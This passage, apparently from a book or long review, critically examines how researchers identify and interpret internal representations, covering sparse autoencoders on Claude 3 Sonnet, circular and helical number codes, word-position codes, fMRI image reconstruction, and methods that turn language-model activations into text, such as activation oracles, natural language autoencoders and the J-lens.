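Elhage and colleagues call such an arrangement superposition. It appeared in their small networks when each feature was rarely present. When features were present most of the time, the networks represented only the most important ones, each in its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what this implies about real networks. But if real networks use superposition too, a single neuron will often not stand for any one content. In the example, the second number in the activation changes when either B or C is present, so by itself it stands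 for neither.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If a model packs many contents into the same neurons, researchers need a way to separate them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few parts at a time. They applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. The method has four steps:

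1. The researchers run text through the model and record its activations *x* at the middle layer.
2. An encoder converts *x* into a much longer list of numbers, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, with one number for each feature. Each is a weighted sum of the numbers in *x* plus a constant, and the encoder replaces negative results with zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild *x*. Each feature has its own vector *d*ᵢ, and the decoder computes *x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where *b* is a constant.
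4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to make the average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖ as small as possible.

The squared error makes the copy accurate. The sum multiplied by λ penalizes the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero for any piece of text. After training, the vectors *d*ᵢ form a kind of dictionary of directions, and the numbers *f*ᵢ show which directions are active and how strongly.

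Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token (a word or part of a word), and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. The remaining variation, up to 35 per cent, was missing from the autoencoders' copy of the activations and may include things that the model uses.

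The four steps find candidate vehicles without using any content, such as a bridge or a city, and people or other models add the labels later. The steps rely on statistical patterns at a single layer and don't check what the rest of the model does with the candidates, so the ambiguity that worried Williams's reader matters here.

### The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature

Templeton and colleagues use two names for the best-known feature. The first, "34M/31164353", identifies a direction in the largest dictionary, whatever that direction represents. The second, "Golden Gate Bridge", is a hypothesis about what it represents, suggested by examples of the texts that activate the feature most strongly. All the examples they show from the top 20 mention the bridge.

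They then checked the label on roughly 1,000 activations of the feature. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated each one from 0, if the label was unrelated to the text, to 3, if it clearly fitted the words that activated the feature. Nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were also on references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. Templeton and colleagues had chosen the feature because its meaning seemed straightforward, so its scores are weak evidence about typical features. In a broader test, Claude 3 Opus wrote descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons and used them to predict activations on new text. On average, the features were easier to describe and predict than the neurons.

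These ratings measure specificity (how often the label fits when the feature is active) but not sensitivity (how often the feature is active when the label fits). A feature that responded to 30 out of 100 passages about the bridge and to nothing else would get perfect ratings, although its content might be narrower, such as the bridge as a place to visit. Templeton and colleagues say they found sensitivity difficult to measure. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature had the highest average activity of any feature in each sentence. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, though they had trained the autoencoder only on text. These results are good evidence that the feature does not depend on the English name.

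They also tested whether the direction affects what the model writes by fixing the feature at ten times its maximum activation. The model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the direction influences its answers in a way related to the bridge. However, the intervention pushed the feature far outside its normal range, and its effect there may differ from its usual role. Even if the direction normally represents the bridge, that does not explain why the model would claim to be the bridge.

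Interventions on two other features give more exact evidence. One was active at a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. To test whether it detected spelling mistakes in general, the researchers put "rihgt" into an English sentence, and the feature stayed inactive. It did respond to similar mistakes in other programming languages, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so they concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. When they raised its activation, the model predicted an error message for a correct program. When they set it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output a faulty program would have given without the fault.

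The other feature responded to the names of functions that add numbers. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a function that multiplies two numbers and asked what it returns for 1 and 2. The model normally output 2, but when they raised the feature to five times its maximum, it output 3, with an explanation that the function returns a sum. The label "addition" predicts exactly that answer, whereas many labels could explain why a model starts to write about a bridge.

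The "Golden Gate Bridge" label leaves open exactly what the direction represents. It could be the bridge itself, the fact that the text mentions it, or San Francisco landmarks, with the bridge as the central example. Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why the direction responds weakly to other landmarks: weak activity may represent related ideas or low confidence, the autoencoder may have separated the directions badly, or the label may be slightly wrong.

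Researchers have stronger evidence for some features of simpler networks. Olah and colleagues rotated pictures of curves and saw the response pass from one curve detector to the next. They found that later neurons use the curve detectors to recognise circles, and they rebuilt the detectors with weights set by hand. These tests cover what activates the neurons, how they work and what the network uses them for.

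### One direction or several parts?

The label also leaves open questions about code. The vehicle is probably not a single neuron, since in a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent of features had no neuron in any earlier layer whose activity correlated with theirs above 0.3. But this does not show that the model has a separate item for the bridge.

Suppose a model represents "bridge" along one axis and "San Francisco" along another, and text about the Golden Gate Bridge produces the activation (4, 3). A dictionary with only these two directions rebuilds it with activities of 4 and 3, which add up to 7. A larger dictionary could also contain the direction (0.8, 0.6), which rebuilds it with a single activity of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is lower for the single direction. The autoencoder would then have a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, although in this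 example the model itself combines two separate directions.

Steering along the new direction would not show the difference, because it would raise both parts at once. A more informative intervention would keep the "bridge" part and replace the "San Francisco" part with one for New York. If the model then writes about the Brooklyn Bridge, it uses the parts separately.

Real autoencoders also give different lists of features depending on how researchers set them up. The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet describe the same layer but contain about 1.0 million, 2.7 million and 12 million features, excluding those that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. A feature labelled "popular tourist attractions" in the smallest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel, while the largest dictionary has a feature for the bridge alone. A different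 setup can divide one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call "feature splitting", so the number of features does not show how many concepts the model has.

Williams and colleagues argue that feature splitting looks like a problem only if a network has a single correct set of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without treating one level as the only real one, and researchers could likewise choose the dictionary that best helps them control a model or detect deception. This is a good reason not to look for one correct dictionary size. But whether the model can change the city while keeping the bridge depends on what happens inside it, not on which dictionary researchers find useful.

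### Days on a circle and numbers on a helix

A dictionary of labels can also hide how the vehicles relate to one another. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Engels and colleagues that language models represent the days of the week and the months in circles. The models use these circles for modular arithmetic, where counting returns to the beginning after it reaches the end, as in "four days after Friday".

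A system could represent the days of the week in several codes, including a circle. In the next table, the number code runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. The circle code places Monday at 0 degrees and each later day 360/7 (about 51.4) degrees further around.

| Code | Friday | Distance from Sunday to Monday | Finding the day four days after Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 4 | Six times the distance from Monday to Tuesday | Add 4 to get 8, then subtract 7 to get 1, Tuesday |
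| A separate direction for each day, all at right angles | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | The same as between any two days | Look up the answer in a stored list |
| A circle | 205.7 degrees | The same as between any two neighbouring days | Turn by 205.7 degrees to reach 411.4, which is the same as 51.4, Tuesday |

The word "circle" describes how a model's activations for the seven days are arranged relative to one another in a plane that researchers have chosen within a many-dimensional space. The chips that store the activations contain no physical ring, and the model need not represent a week as round. The code shares one relation with its content, since the last day is next to the first in both. This is a second-order resemblance, and the same arrangement would fit the seven notes of a musical scale equally well.

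Finding seven points on a circle, one for each day of the week, also does not show that a model uses the rest of the circle. Researchers could test this by moving an activation to the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday. If the model then acts as if the day were uncertain, or as if it were midnight, the point has a content. But the model may treat the point as one of the two days.

A sparse autoencoder could miss the circle because its penalty on total activity favours a separate feature for each day. On a circle of radius 1, each of these seven features can rebuild its day with an activity of 1. If the dictionary used the horizontal and vertical axes instead, Tuesday would need activities of about 0.62 and 0.78, a total of about 1.4. The seven features would be labelled "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, and these labels would leave out the angles that make the arithmetic easy.

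Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in 2025 that language models represent whole numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. A simple version has one turn for every ten numbers and gives each number *n* the height *n* and the angle 36*n* degrees. The number 27 then has a height of 27 and an angle of 252 degrees. Adding 5 raises the height to 32 and turns the angle by 180 degrees to 432, which is the same as 72. Every number that ends in 2 has this angle, so a system that can read the height only to within 3 can still identify 32 as the one number in that range that ends in 2.

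The helix and the written numeral "27" can have the same content in different codes. Like the helix, the numeral represents the last digit separately, but it has no counterpart to the helix's gradual change in height. Neither code shows whether 27 stands for a quantity of sheep, a house number or somebody's age.

### Who chases whom

The circle shows one way a list of separate features can leave out part of a code, and sentences show another. McCoy and colleagues point out that if a model only added up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would produce the same activation. A model could avoid this by having one direction for "cats as the one who chases" and another for "cats as the one chased", but covering every word in every position would take a huge number of directions.

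McCoy and colleagues instead propose a code that gives each word and each position in the sentence its own vector. For each word, the code multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in its position's vector, then adds the resulting lists of products across the sentence. For example, leaving out the verb, "cats" could be (2, 1), "dogs" (1, 3), the subject position (1, 1) and the object position (1, −1).

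| | "Cats chase dogs" | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the word vectors | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Words combined with positions | (3, 1, 4, −2) | (3, −1, 4, 2) |

The system can recover the subject by averaging the first two numbers and then the last two. This gives (2, 1), or "cats", for one sentence and (1, 3), or "dogs", for the other. No number represents one word alone, so someone who inspected the four numbers separately would not find one that stands for "cats" or for the subject.

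McCoy and colleagues tested the proposal by replacing networks' activations with vectors built in this way. They report that this changed the networks' behaviour little, and that the approximation worked for seven large language models. They also edited the activation for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. When they fitted the code only to sentences in which "scientist" was not the subject, it still worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. This is good evidence that the models combine words and positions systematically, because one could not predict the missing combination from a list of unrelated directions.

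Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, distinguish which concepts a model encodes from the structure it uses to encode them. To study structure, they chose tasks where they could be fairly sure of the content, such as copying or reversing six numbers. They trained small networks on these tasks and constructed vectors to approximate the networks' activations. Although these vectors accounted for only about 94 per cent of the variation in the activations, the networks still gave the correct output 99.97 per cent of the time when the vectors replaced the real activations.

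The fit was looser for large language models. The constructed vectors accounted for over 60 per cent of the variation, and the sentences all had the same subject-verb-object pattern. The remaining variation could contain other contents or a different code. Zhang and McCoy also show that linear probes and sparse autoencoders would work on a code of this kind. An autoencoder's success is therefore poor evidence that a model merely adds up independent features.

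### Features without a name

Every example so far has had a human label, even if an uncertain one. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether a model could also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They distinguish identifying a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might locate a direction, measure when it is active and predict the effects of changing it without knowing what it represents. A name like "34M/31164353" would be enough for such experiments. They also argue that the shape of a code does not determine whether people can understand its content, since a circle or a single direction could represent a familiar or an unfamiliar distinction.

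They argue formally that an idealised space of activations has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so no language could describe them all. This is true, but it is also true of an idealised thermometer whose reading can vary continuously, so it does not show that language models use unknown concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use any distinctions of this kind.

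A feature may also lack a name because researchers don't yet understand it. Olah and colleagues at first did not understand neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a small region and smooth texture on the other. There was no common word for this property, but the researchers could describe it once they had found it. They think these neurons help the network find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background.

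Researchers can sometimes compare models without naming what the models do. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built 600 small networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six methods, four based on sorting and two on counting. Using only similarities between activations, Sun and Toneva could distinguish networks that shared a method from networks that did not. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. Like other similarity data, these scores do not show what the activations represent.

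When nobody can name what a direction represents, researchers may also have chosen the wrong vehicle. Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the neuron for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs represents a category that people lack, because the images that activate it most strongly show these things separately and no property that they share. Researchers could also test the idea by checking how later parts of the network use the neuron. If those parts treat cats and cars alike whenever it is active, the neuron may represent a single category, but if they use other neurons to tell the two apart, it is more likely to be a shared part of several vehicles.

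## Turning brain scans into pictures and activations into sentences

A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is plainly something that people attached to a direction. This step is harder to notice when a method turns a brain scan into what looks like a photograph, or a language model's activations into English sentences, and readers can easily mistake the result for the internal state itself. In both cases, a trained generator produces a sharp picture or fluent English even when the scan or the activations supply very little information, so some of the detail may come from the generator.

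### From a scan to a picture

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, divide systems that turn brain scans into pictures into a translator, a set of features and a generator. The features are numbers that an existing AI model computes from an image. Researchers show a person in an fMRI scanner thousands of photographs and fit the translator to predict each photograph's features from the person's voxel activity. Later they scan the person looking at a new photograph, use the translator to predict its features from the scan, and have the generator draw a picture from those features.

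In an early system by Miyawaki and colleagues, almost everything in the picture came from the brain scan rather than from a generator. They trained separate decoders for the contrast at each place in a 10-by-10 grid and combined the outputs. After training on only 400 random patterns, the system could reconstruct shapes such as crosses and letters, although the grid allows 2¹⁰⁰ different patterns. An error in one decoder would produce a wrong patch in one place.

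Many recent systems use the Natural Scenes Dataset. According to *Brain decoding* (2023), it contains scans of eight people who together saw 73,000 photographs, with each person seeing up to 10,000 of them three times each. Brain-Diffuser, by Ozcelik and VanRullen, fits linear models that translate these scans into features, using the same penalty on large weights as the probe that recovered latitudes from Llama-2. Some of the features produce an initial image. The others, which come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, guide a diffusion model (a type of image generator) as it turns the initial image into the final picture.

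Some of these CLIP features come from captions rather than photographs. For each training photograph, the researchers average the features of five captions that people wrote for it. The translator therefore learns to turn brain activity into something close to a description, which the diffusion model then uses to generate an image.

### Five bits from the scan and five from a guess

Suppose somebody looks at one of 1,024 equally likely photographs. Identifying it takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The photographs fall into 32 groups of 32, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis matches, and the scan shows only which group the photograph belongs to. This supplies 5 bits, because 2⁵ is 32. If the group is giraffes, the generator then draws a particular giraffe in a particular pose, guessing the other 5 bits. If it always draws one of the 32 photographs in the group, it will draw the right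 one once in 32 attempts on average, and the wrong ones will look just as sharp.

A common test compares the drawn picture with the right photograph and one other, and counts a success if the picture is more like the right one. The right photograph can be paired with any of 1,023 other photographs. The system always succeeds when the other photograph is one of the 992 from other groups, and succeeds half the time when it is one of the 31 from the same group, so its score is (992 + 15.5) / 1,023, or 98.5 per cent.

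| Test | The scan supplies 5 bits | The scan supplies 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| The picture is sharp | Always | Always |
| It is more like the right photograph than a random other one | 98.5 per cent | 100 per cent |
| It shows the right photograph out of all 1,024 | 3.1 per cent | 100 per cent |
| The best of five attempts shows the right photograph | 14.7 per cent | 100 per cent |

The last row assumes that the five guesses are independent and that someone who knows the answer picks the best one. Picking this way raises the success rate almost fivefold without using any more information from the scan.

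*Phantom Evidence* (2026) makes the same point with probabilities. A realistic picture is about equally likely whether or not its details come from the brain, so its realism is no evidence either way. In a hard identification test with 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed about 90 per cent of the time and a spurious one about 1 per cent, so success is strong evidence that the reconstruction is genuine.

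The number of bits measures how much information the scan contains, not how the brain stores it. The 5 bits in the example could come from a stored picture of a giraffe or from the word "giraffe". The generator would produce a picture in either case, because pictures are all it can produce.

### Tests with new kinds of picture

Shirakawa and colleagues tested Brain-Diffuser and a similar system by Takagi and Nishimoto. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, both systems largely captured what the photographs showed. On Deeprecon, a dataset whose training and test photographs come from different categories, their pictures still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. Even when people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the systems produced realistic scenes. An older method that uses visual features but no captions gave faithful results on both datasets.

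To find out why the two systems did better on the Natural Scenes Dataset, the researchers examined its photographs and found that the caption features formed only about 40 clusters, each of which could be described by a single word, such as "airplane" or "giraffe". The test photographs mostly fell into the same clusters as the training photographs, and many closely resembled a training photograph even in layout.

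Deeprecon also has far fewer training photographs, which could explain part of the drop. Shirakawa and colleagues used the larger dataset to separate the effect of new categories from the effect of less data. They removed one cluster at a time, such as skiing, from the training data and tested whether the translated features of that cluster's test photographs were closest to the right cluster. Accuracy was often 0 per cent, but it was much higher when they trained on the same number of photographs with the cluster included, so the low accuracy was not due to the amount of data.

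A linear translator has this weakness because its output is always a weighted sum of the features in its training data. Suppose giraffes have the features (1, 0, 0) and tennis matches have (0, 1, 0). Any weighted sum of the two has a zero in third place, whatever the scan, so a translator trained only on giraffes and tennis can never produce (0, 0, 1) for skiing. In simulations, adding enough different clusters solved the problem, but adding more examples of the same few clusters did not.

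The generator can also cause errors. When the researchers gave each generator the true features of a photograph instead of features decoded from a brain scan, the two caption-based systems produced the right sort of thing but not the same picture. They would therefore fail to reproduce what a person saw even if the features were decoded perfectly.

In one test, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values among the test photographs, which should destroy any information about which photograph the person had seen. They still got convincing results when they followed Takagi and Nishimoto's procedure of generating five pictures and keeping the one most like the original. Takagi and Nishimoto later changed the procedure to show three of the five pictures, chosen at random.

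Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that such reconstructions are largely a blend of classification and hallucination. The tests support this well for the two systems, but they do not show that scans contain only categories. The best evidence on the developers' side comes from *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (2023), which introduced a system called MindEye and appeared before the criticism. For one participant, MindEye used brain activity to pick the right photograph 93.2 per cent of the time from 982 candidates, which included more than a dozen pictures of zebras. Choosing among 982 photographs takes almost 10 bits of information, while choosing among 40 clusters takes only about 5.3, so the scans must have contained information about individual photographs.

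Success in a retrieval test does not show where the details in a generated picture come from. In retrieval, the scan only has to supply enough information to choose among finished photographs. A generator has to produce the picture itself, and it may fill in details such as a zebra's stripes from its training.

### Pictures of what people imagine

Imagined pictures are harder to check because the researcher cannot photograph them. Kneeland, Scotti and colleagues released the NSD-Imagery dataset in 2025 to help with this. Scotti also led the work on MindEye, so some of the developers are now building harder tests. *Towards Interpretable Visual Decoding with Attention to Brain Representations* (2025) describes the dataset as 576 trials for each of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, covering simple geometric patterns, natural scenes and concepts named by words. The paper uses it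 to test a system trained only on scans of people looking at photographs. *AVID* (2026) adds scans of people whose mental images were prompted by sounds.

The geometric patterns are especially useful for spotting details that the generator adds. If somebody imagines a plain bar and the system draws a lamp post in a street, the street probably comes from the generator. When somebody imagines a natural scene, the researcher could easily attribute details to the scan that the generator added because they suit the category.

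*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of this research, describes how the output approaches the generator's typical picture for the inferred category as it depends less on the scan. The review recommends giving the system an input with no signal and measuring how good the results seem. It also mentions a reanalysis that raised concerns about selective reporting and circular evaluation in one published imagery result, but draws no conclusion from the reanalysis alone.

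Even an accurate reconstruction of an imagined scene would not show how the brain encodes it. According to *Phantom Evidence*, the brain contains no image, only visual information in some other format, but reconstructions cannot establish this either. The arrangement of activity in visual cortex is relevant evidence, but the translator doesn't depend on it and would work equally well if someone renumbered the voxels and retrained it.

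### From activations to words

The simplest way to express a language model's activations in words uses part of the model itself. At the last layer, the model multiplies its activation by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next. The logit lens applies the same table to an activation from an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

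Other methods use a second language model, or a second copy of the same one, to read activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into this reader while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and checks how the reader continues the prompt. Latent Interpretation Tuning trains the reader to answer questions about the activations it receives.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to more kinds of task. In one test, they used a model trained to play a game in which it helps the user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. A reader that received the model's activations identified both the goal and the secret word. A good guesser could also work out the word from the model's hints, so researchers need to know how well the reader would do with the text alone before concluding that it found something hidden in the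 activations.

### Does the description go beyond the text?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, made this comparison using questions from earlier studies, such as those about a country's currency or an athlete's sport. (They are not the group that trained Othello-GPT.) With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the trained reader and an ordinary copy of the model that was given only the text were each right 64 per cent of the time on average, while Patchscopes was right 38 per cent of the time. With a Mistral model of similar size, the text-only copy scored 68 per cent and the trained reader 61 per cent.

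They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave an ordinary copy of Llama the reconstructed text and the question. Llama did at least as well as the trained reader on four of the six kinds of question. A reader could therefore answer correctly by recovering the words "United States" from the activations and recalling that the currency is the dollar. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion.

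To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target model, whose activations the reader would receive, on their biographies. They used three versions of the biographies. In the first, details such as nationality fitted stereotypes associated with the person's name. In the second, they shuffled the details among the people, and in the third, they made up both the names and the details. The table gives the share of correct answers about a person's country.

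| What the target model had learned | Text alone | Trained reader with activations |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit the name | 36 per cent | 72 per cent |
| Shuffled details | 2 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Made-up names and details | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |

The reader did well only when it could predict the country from the name. When it received activations from the model that had learned the shuffled details, its answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched those details.

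The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because a reader may be unable to name a made-up country it has never encountered, even if the activations identify it. The activations may also contain little of the information in a usable form. In a later version with at most ten possible answers to each question, a simple probe fitted directly to the activations was right only 18 to 38 per cent of the time.

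Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the reader had learned about the made-up people and the target model had not. The reader still answered correctly 12 to 45 per cent of the time. Some correct answers would be lucky guesses, because the lists of possible answers were short, but the higher scores suggest that the reader recovered a name from the activations and supplied the facts from its own training.

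These experiments used fairly small models and mostly short-answer questions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They subtracted the activations of an original model from those of a version trained to conceal a secret word, and had a reader describe the difference. For most of the models they tried, the description revealed the word. If both versions process the same text, subtraction should remove much of the text's own contribution, so the result is better evidence that the reader can detect something the model learned in training.

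### Sentences that identify without describing

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder, a method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns to rebuild activations, but it represents them as English text instead of a list of features. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short description. Another copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

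In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that success at this task does not make a description true. Suppose a model has three possible activations, for a cat, a dog and a horse. The verbalizer could write "This is about rain" for the cat, "This is about cheese" for the dog and "This is about chess" for the horse. If the reconstructor has learned the same pairings, it will rebuild every activation perfectly, even though all three sentences are false.

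To keep the descriptions readable, the developers train the verbalizer before the main training on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. During the main training, they penalise it for moving too far from the style of these summaries. These steps discourage strange codes but do not check whether a description is true. They also train the verbalizer to summarise the text, which makes it harder to tell whether a description contains anything else.

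For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. Such a match may prove little about the quality of the descriptions, because a description can identify an activation without explaining what it represents. In an experiment by Chalnev on a related method, reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions picked the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better. Chalnev took the high score mostly as evidence that activations could be translated into text and back, not that the descriptions were good.

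These descriptions tend to include unsupported claims. To address this, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained the reconstructor to model the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of a single best guess. This slowed the growth of unsupported claims during training, but the descriptions still need to be checked.

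Interventions can test a description regardless of how convincing it is. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the verbalizer's description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, turned both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments connect a state to the model's behaviour. They object only to calling the state a "belief", as the developers did in another experiment, because the edit could have the same effect if the state were an instruction or a disposition to give a certain answer.

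### Representations that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This method does not need a second model to interpret activations. It corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which assumes that every layer uses the same code as the final layer.

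A toy model with two numbers per activation shows the problem. At its last layer, the first number is the score for "ant" and the second is the score for "spider". At an earlier layer, the order is reversed. If the earlier activation is (3, 1), the logit lens decodes it as "ant", but it becomes (1, 3) at the last layer, which makes the model more likely to write "spider".

The J-lens estimates how the code changes between layers. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues compute

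*J* = average of ∂*h*′ / ∂*h*

Here *h* is the activation at that layer, and *h*′ is the activation at the last layer, at the same place in the text or later. The fraction is a table showing how much a tiny change in each number of *h* changes each number of *h*′. *J* is the average of this table over many places in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by *J* and then applying the model's usual output step gives a list of tokens that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. In the toy model, *J* swaps the two numbers, so the lens gives "spider" for (3, 1).

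The method also gives every token a direction at each layer. The researchers use "J-space" to mean the activations that can be made by combining a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25. J-space accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations they studied.

By design, these directions affect what the model writes, so their effect on its reports is unsurprising. If the model has silently chosen soccer and the researchers swap the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", it reports rugby. Experiments on words that appear in neither the question nor the answer are more informative. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. The J-lens listed "spider" at intermediate layers, and when the researchers swapped in the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar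 swaps worked on 70 per cent of 50 questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the effects of swapping the intermediate word and swapping the answer. Swapping the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

The word "workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain in which many separate processes can read a small amount of shared information. Gurnee and colleagues use it for a set of representations that the model can report, call up on request and use in many kinds of reasoning. For example, replacing "France" with "China" in the same way could change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The workspace is not a separate place in the model. The researchers do not claim that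 the model has every part of the brain's supposed workspace, such as the loops that send information back to earlier processes, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), discusses the comparison with the brain. Some of Gurnee and colleagues' final experiments answered questions that the two neuroscientists had raised about earlier drafts.

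One experiment shows that a word can appear in the J-lens's list even when the model doesn't depend on that representation for its task. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the J-lens listed "Spanish" whatever the task. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in it. But it still continued the passage in Spanish.

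The reverse also happens. When the model continued a passage with lines of a certain length, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But the J-lens showed numbers only when the researchers asked the model for the length or for something that depended on it. The model apparently had the information in both cases but put it into this more easily verbalized form only when the task required it.

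### Words as output and words as code

A state that a model can put into words doesn't have to consist of words. The nine-bit record 010011011 can lead a program to print "a square four cells wide", though the record contains no English. The J-lens can output only tokens because the researchers gave it one direction for each token and no others. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), uses an image that pops into somebody's head as an example of accessible brain activity. A method limited to words would have to describe that image in words.

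In one experiment, the model gave the opposite of a Chinese word for "small". The J-lens listed the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. Swapping the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English". The swap shows that these directions affect the answer, but a direction that helps the model write both "big" and its Chinese equivalent could represent size without belonging to either language. The English word would then be one way to express the content rather than the form in which the model stores it.

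The listed words can also suggest an inner voice. When researchers told Claude not to think about something while it copied a sentence, "damn" appeared among the top words in 82 per cent of trials, but it never appeared there when they told Claude to think about it. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure to suppress the thought, but acknowledge that they have not shown that the failure, rather than the instruction itself, causes the word to appear. The measurement concerns a direction that makes "damn" more likely, and does not show that the model has an inner voice saying the word.

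### Controls for the reader's contribution

The experiments on scans and activations use several similar controls. Each one removes or changes either the state or what the reader already knows.

| Control | With a brain scan | With a language model | Sign that the reader supplies the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the state | Shuffle the voxels' values | Give the reader only the input text | The output is just as good |
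| Swap the state | Use a scan from another trial | Use an activation from another text | The output stays the same |
| Test content new to the reader | Leave a category out of the training data | Teach the target model facts the reader lacks | The output shows something familiar instead |
| Supply a known state | Give the generator a photograph's true features | Add a known concept to an activation | The output contains details that nobody put in |

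*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests a method for reading phrases out of activations. The basic J-lens cannot do this because it gives directions only to single tokens. The test swaps the activation and keeps the candidate phrases the same, so any change in their ranking must come from the activation.

A state may contain the content even when a control fails. If the reader can answer correctly from the text alone, the activations may also contain the answer, but the test cannot show whether they do. A reader may also fail on new facts because its training did not prepare it to express them. Li and colleagues therefore suggest looking for cases in which two models respond differently to the same input. Suppose one model has learned that an invented person lives in Lyon and another that she lives in Turin. Both process the same question, and the reader receives activations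 from one of them without being told which. If it answers "Lyon" for the first model and "Turin" for the second, neither the text nor the reader's own knowledge can explain the difference.

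## How to word a claim about an internal state

When researchers first called a mental image a picture, or a rat's knowledge of a maze a map, they were drawing an analogy. In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse described how scientists use analogies, in terms that help writers say how much of an analogy they mean. One of her examples compares gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy is what the two are known to share, such as having mass. The negative analogy is what they are known not to share, such as colour, which only the balls have. The neutral analogy is everything still undecided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains that the neutral part is often the most useful in research because it suggests what to test next. Some of it usually turns out to be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model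 of the atom, which worked well for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

Both sides of the dispute over mental images agreed on much of the negative analogy. Nobody thought that an image has a frame or needs light. Anderson complained that theorists who rejected the idea of pictures in the head had not said which likenesses remained. The experiments were about the neutral part, especially whether the parts of the internal state are laid out like the parts of the scene.

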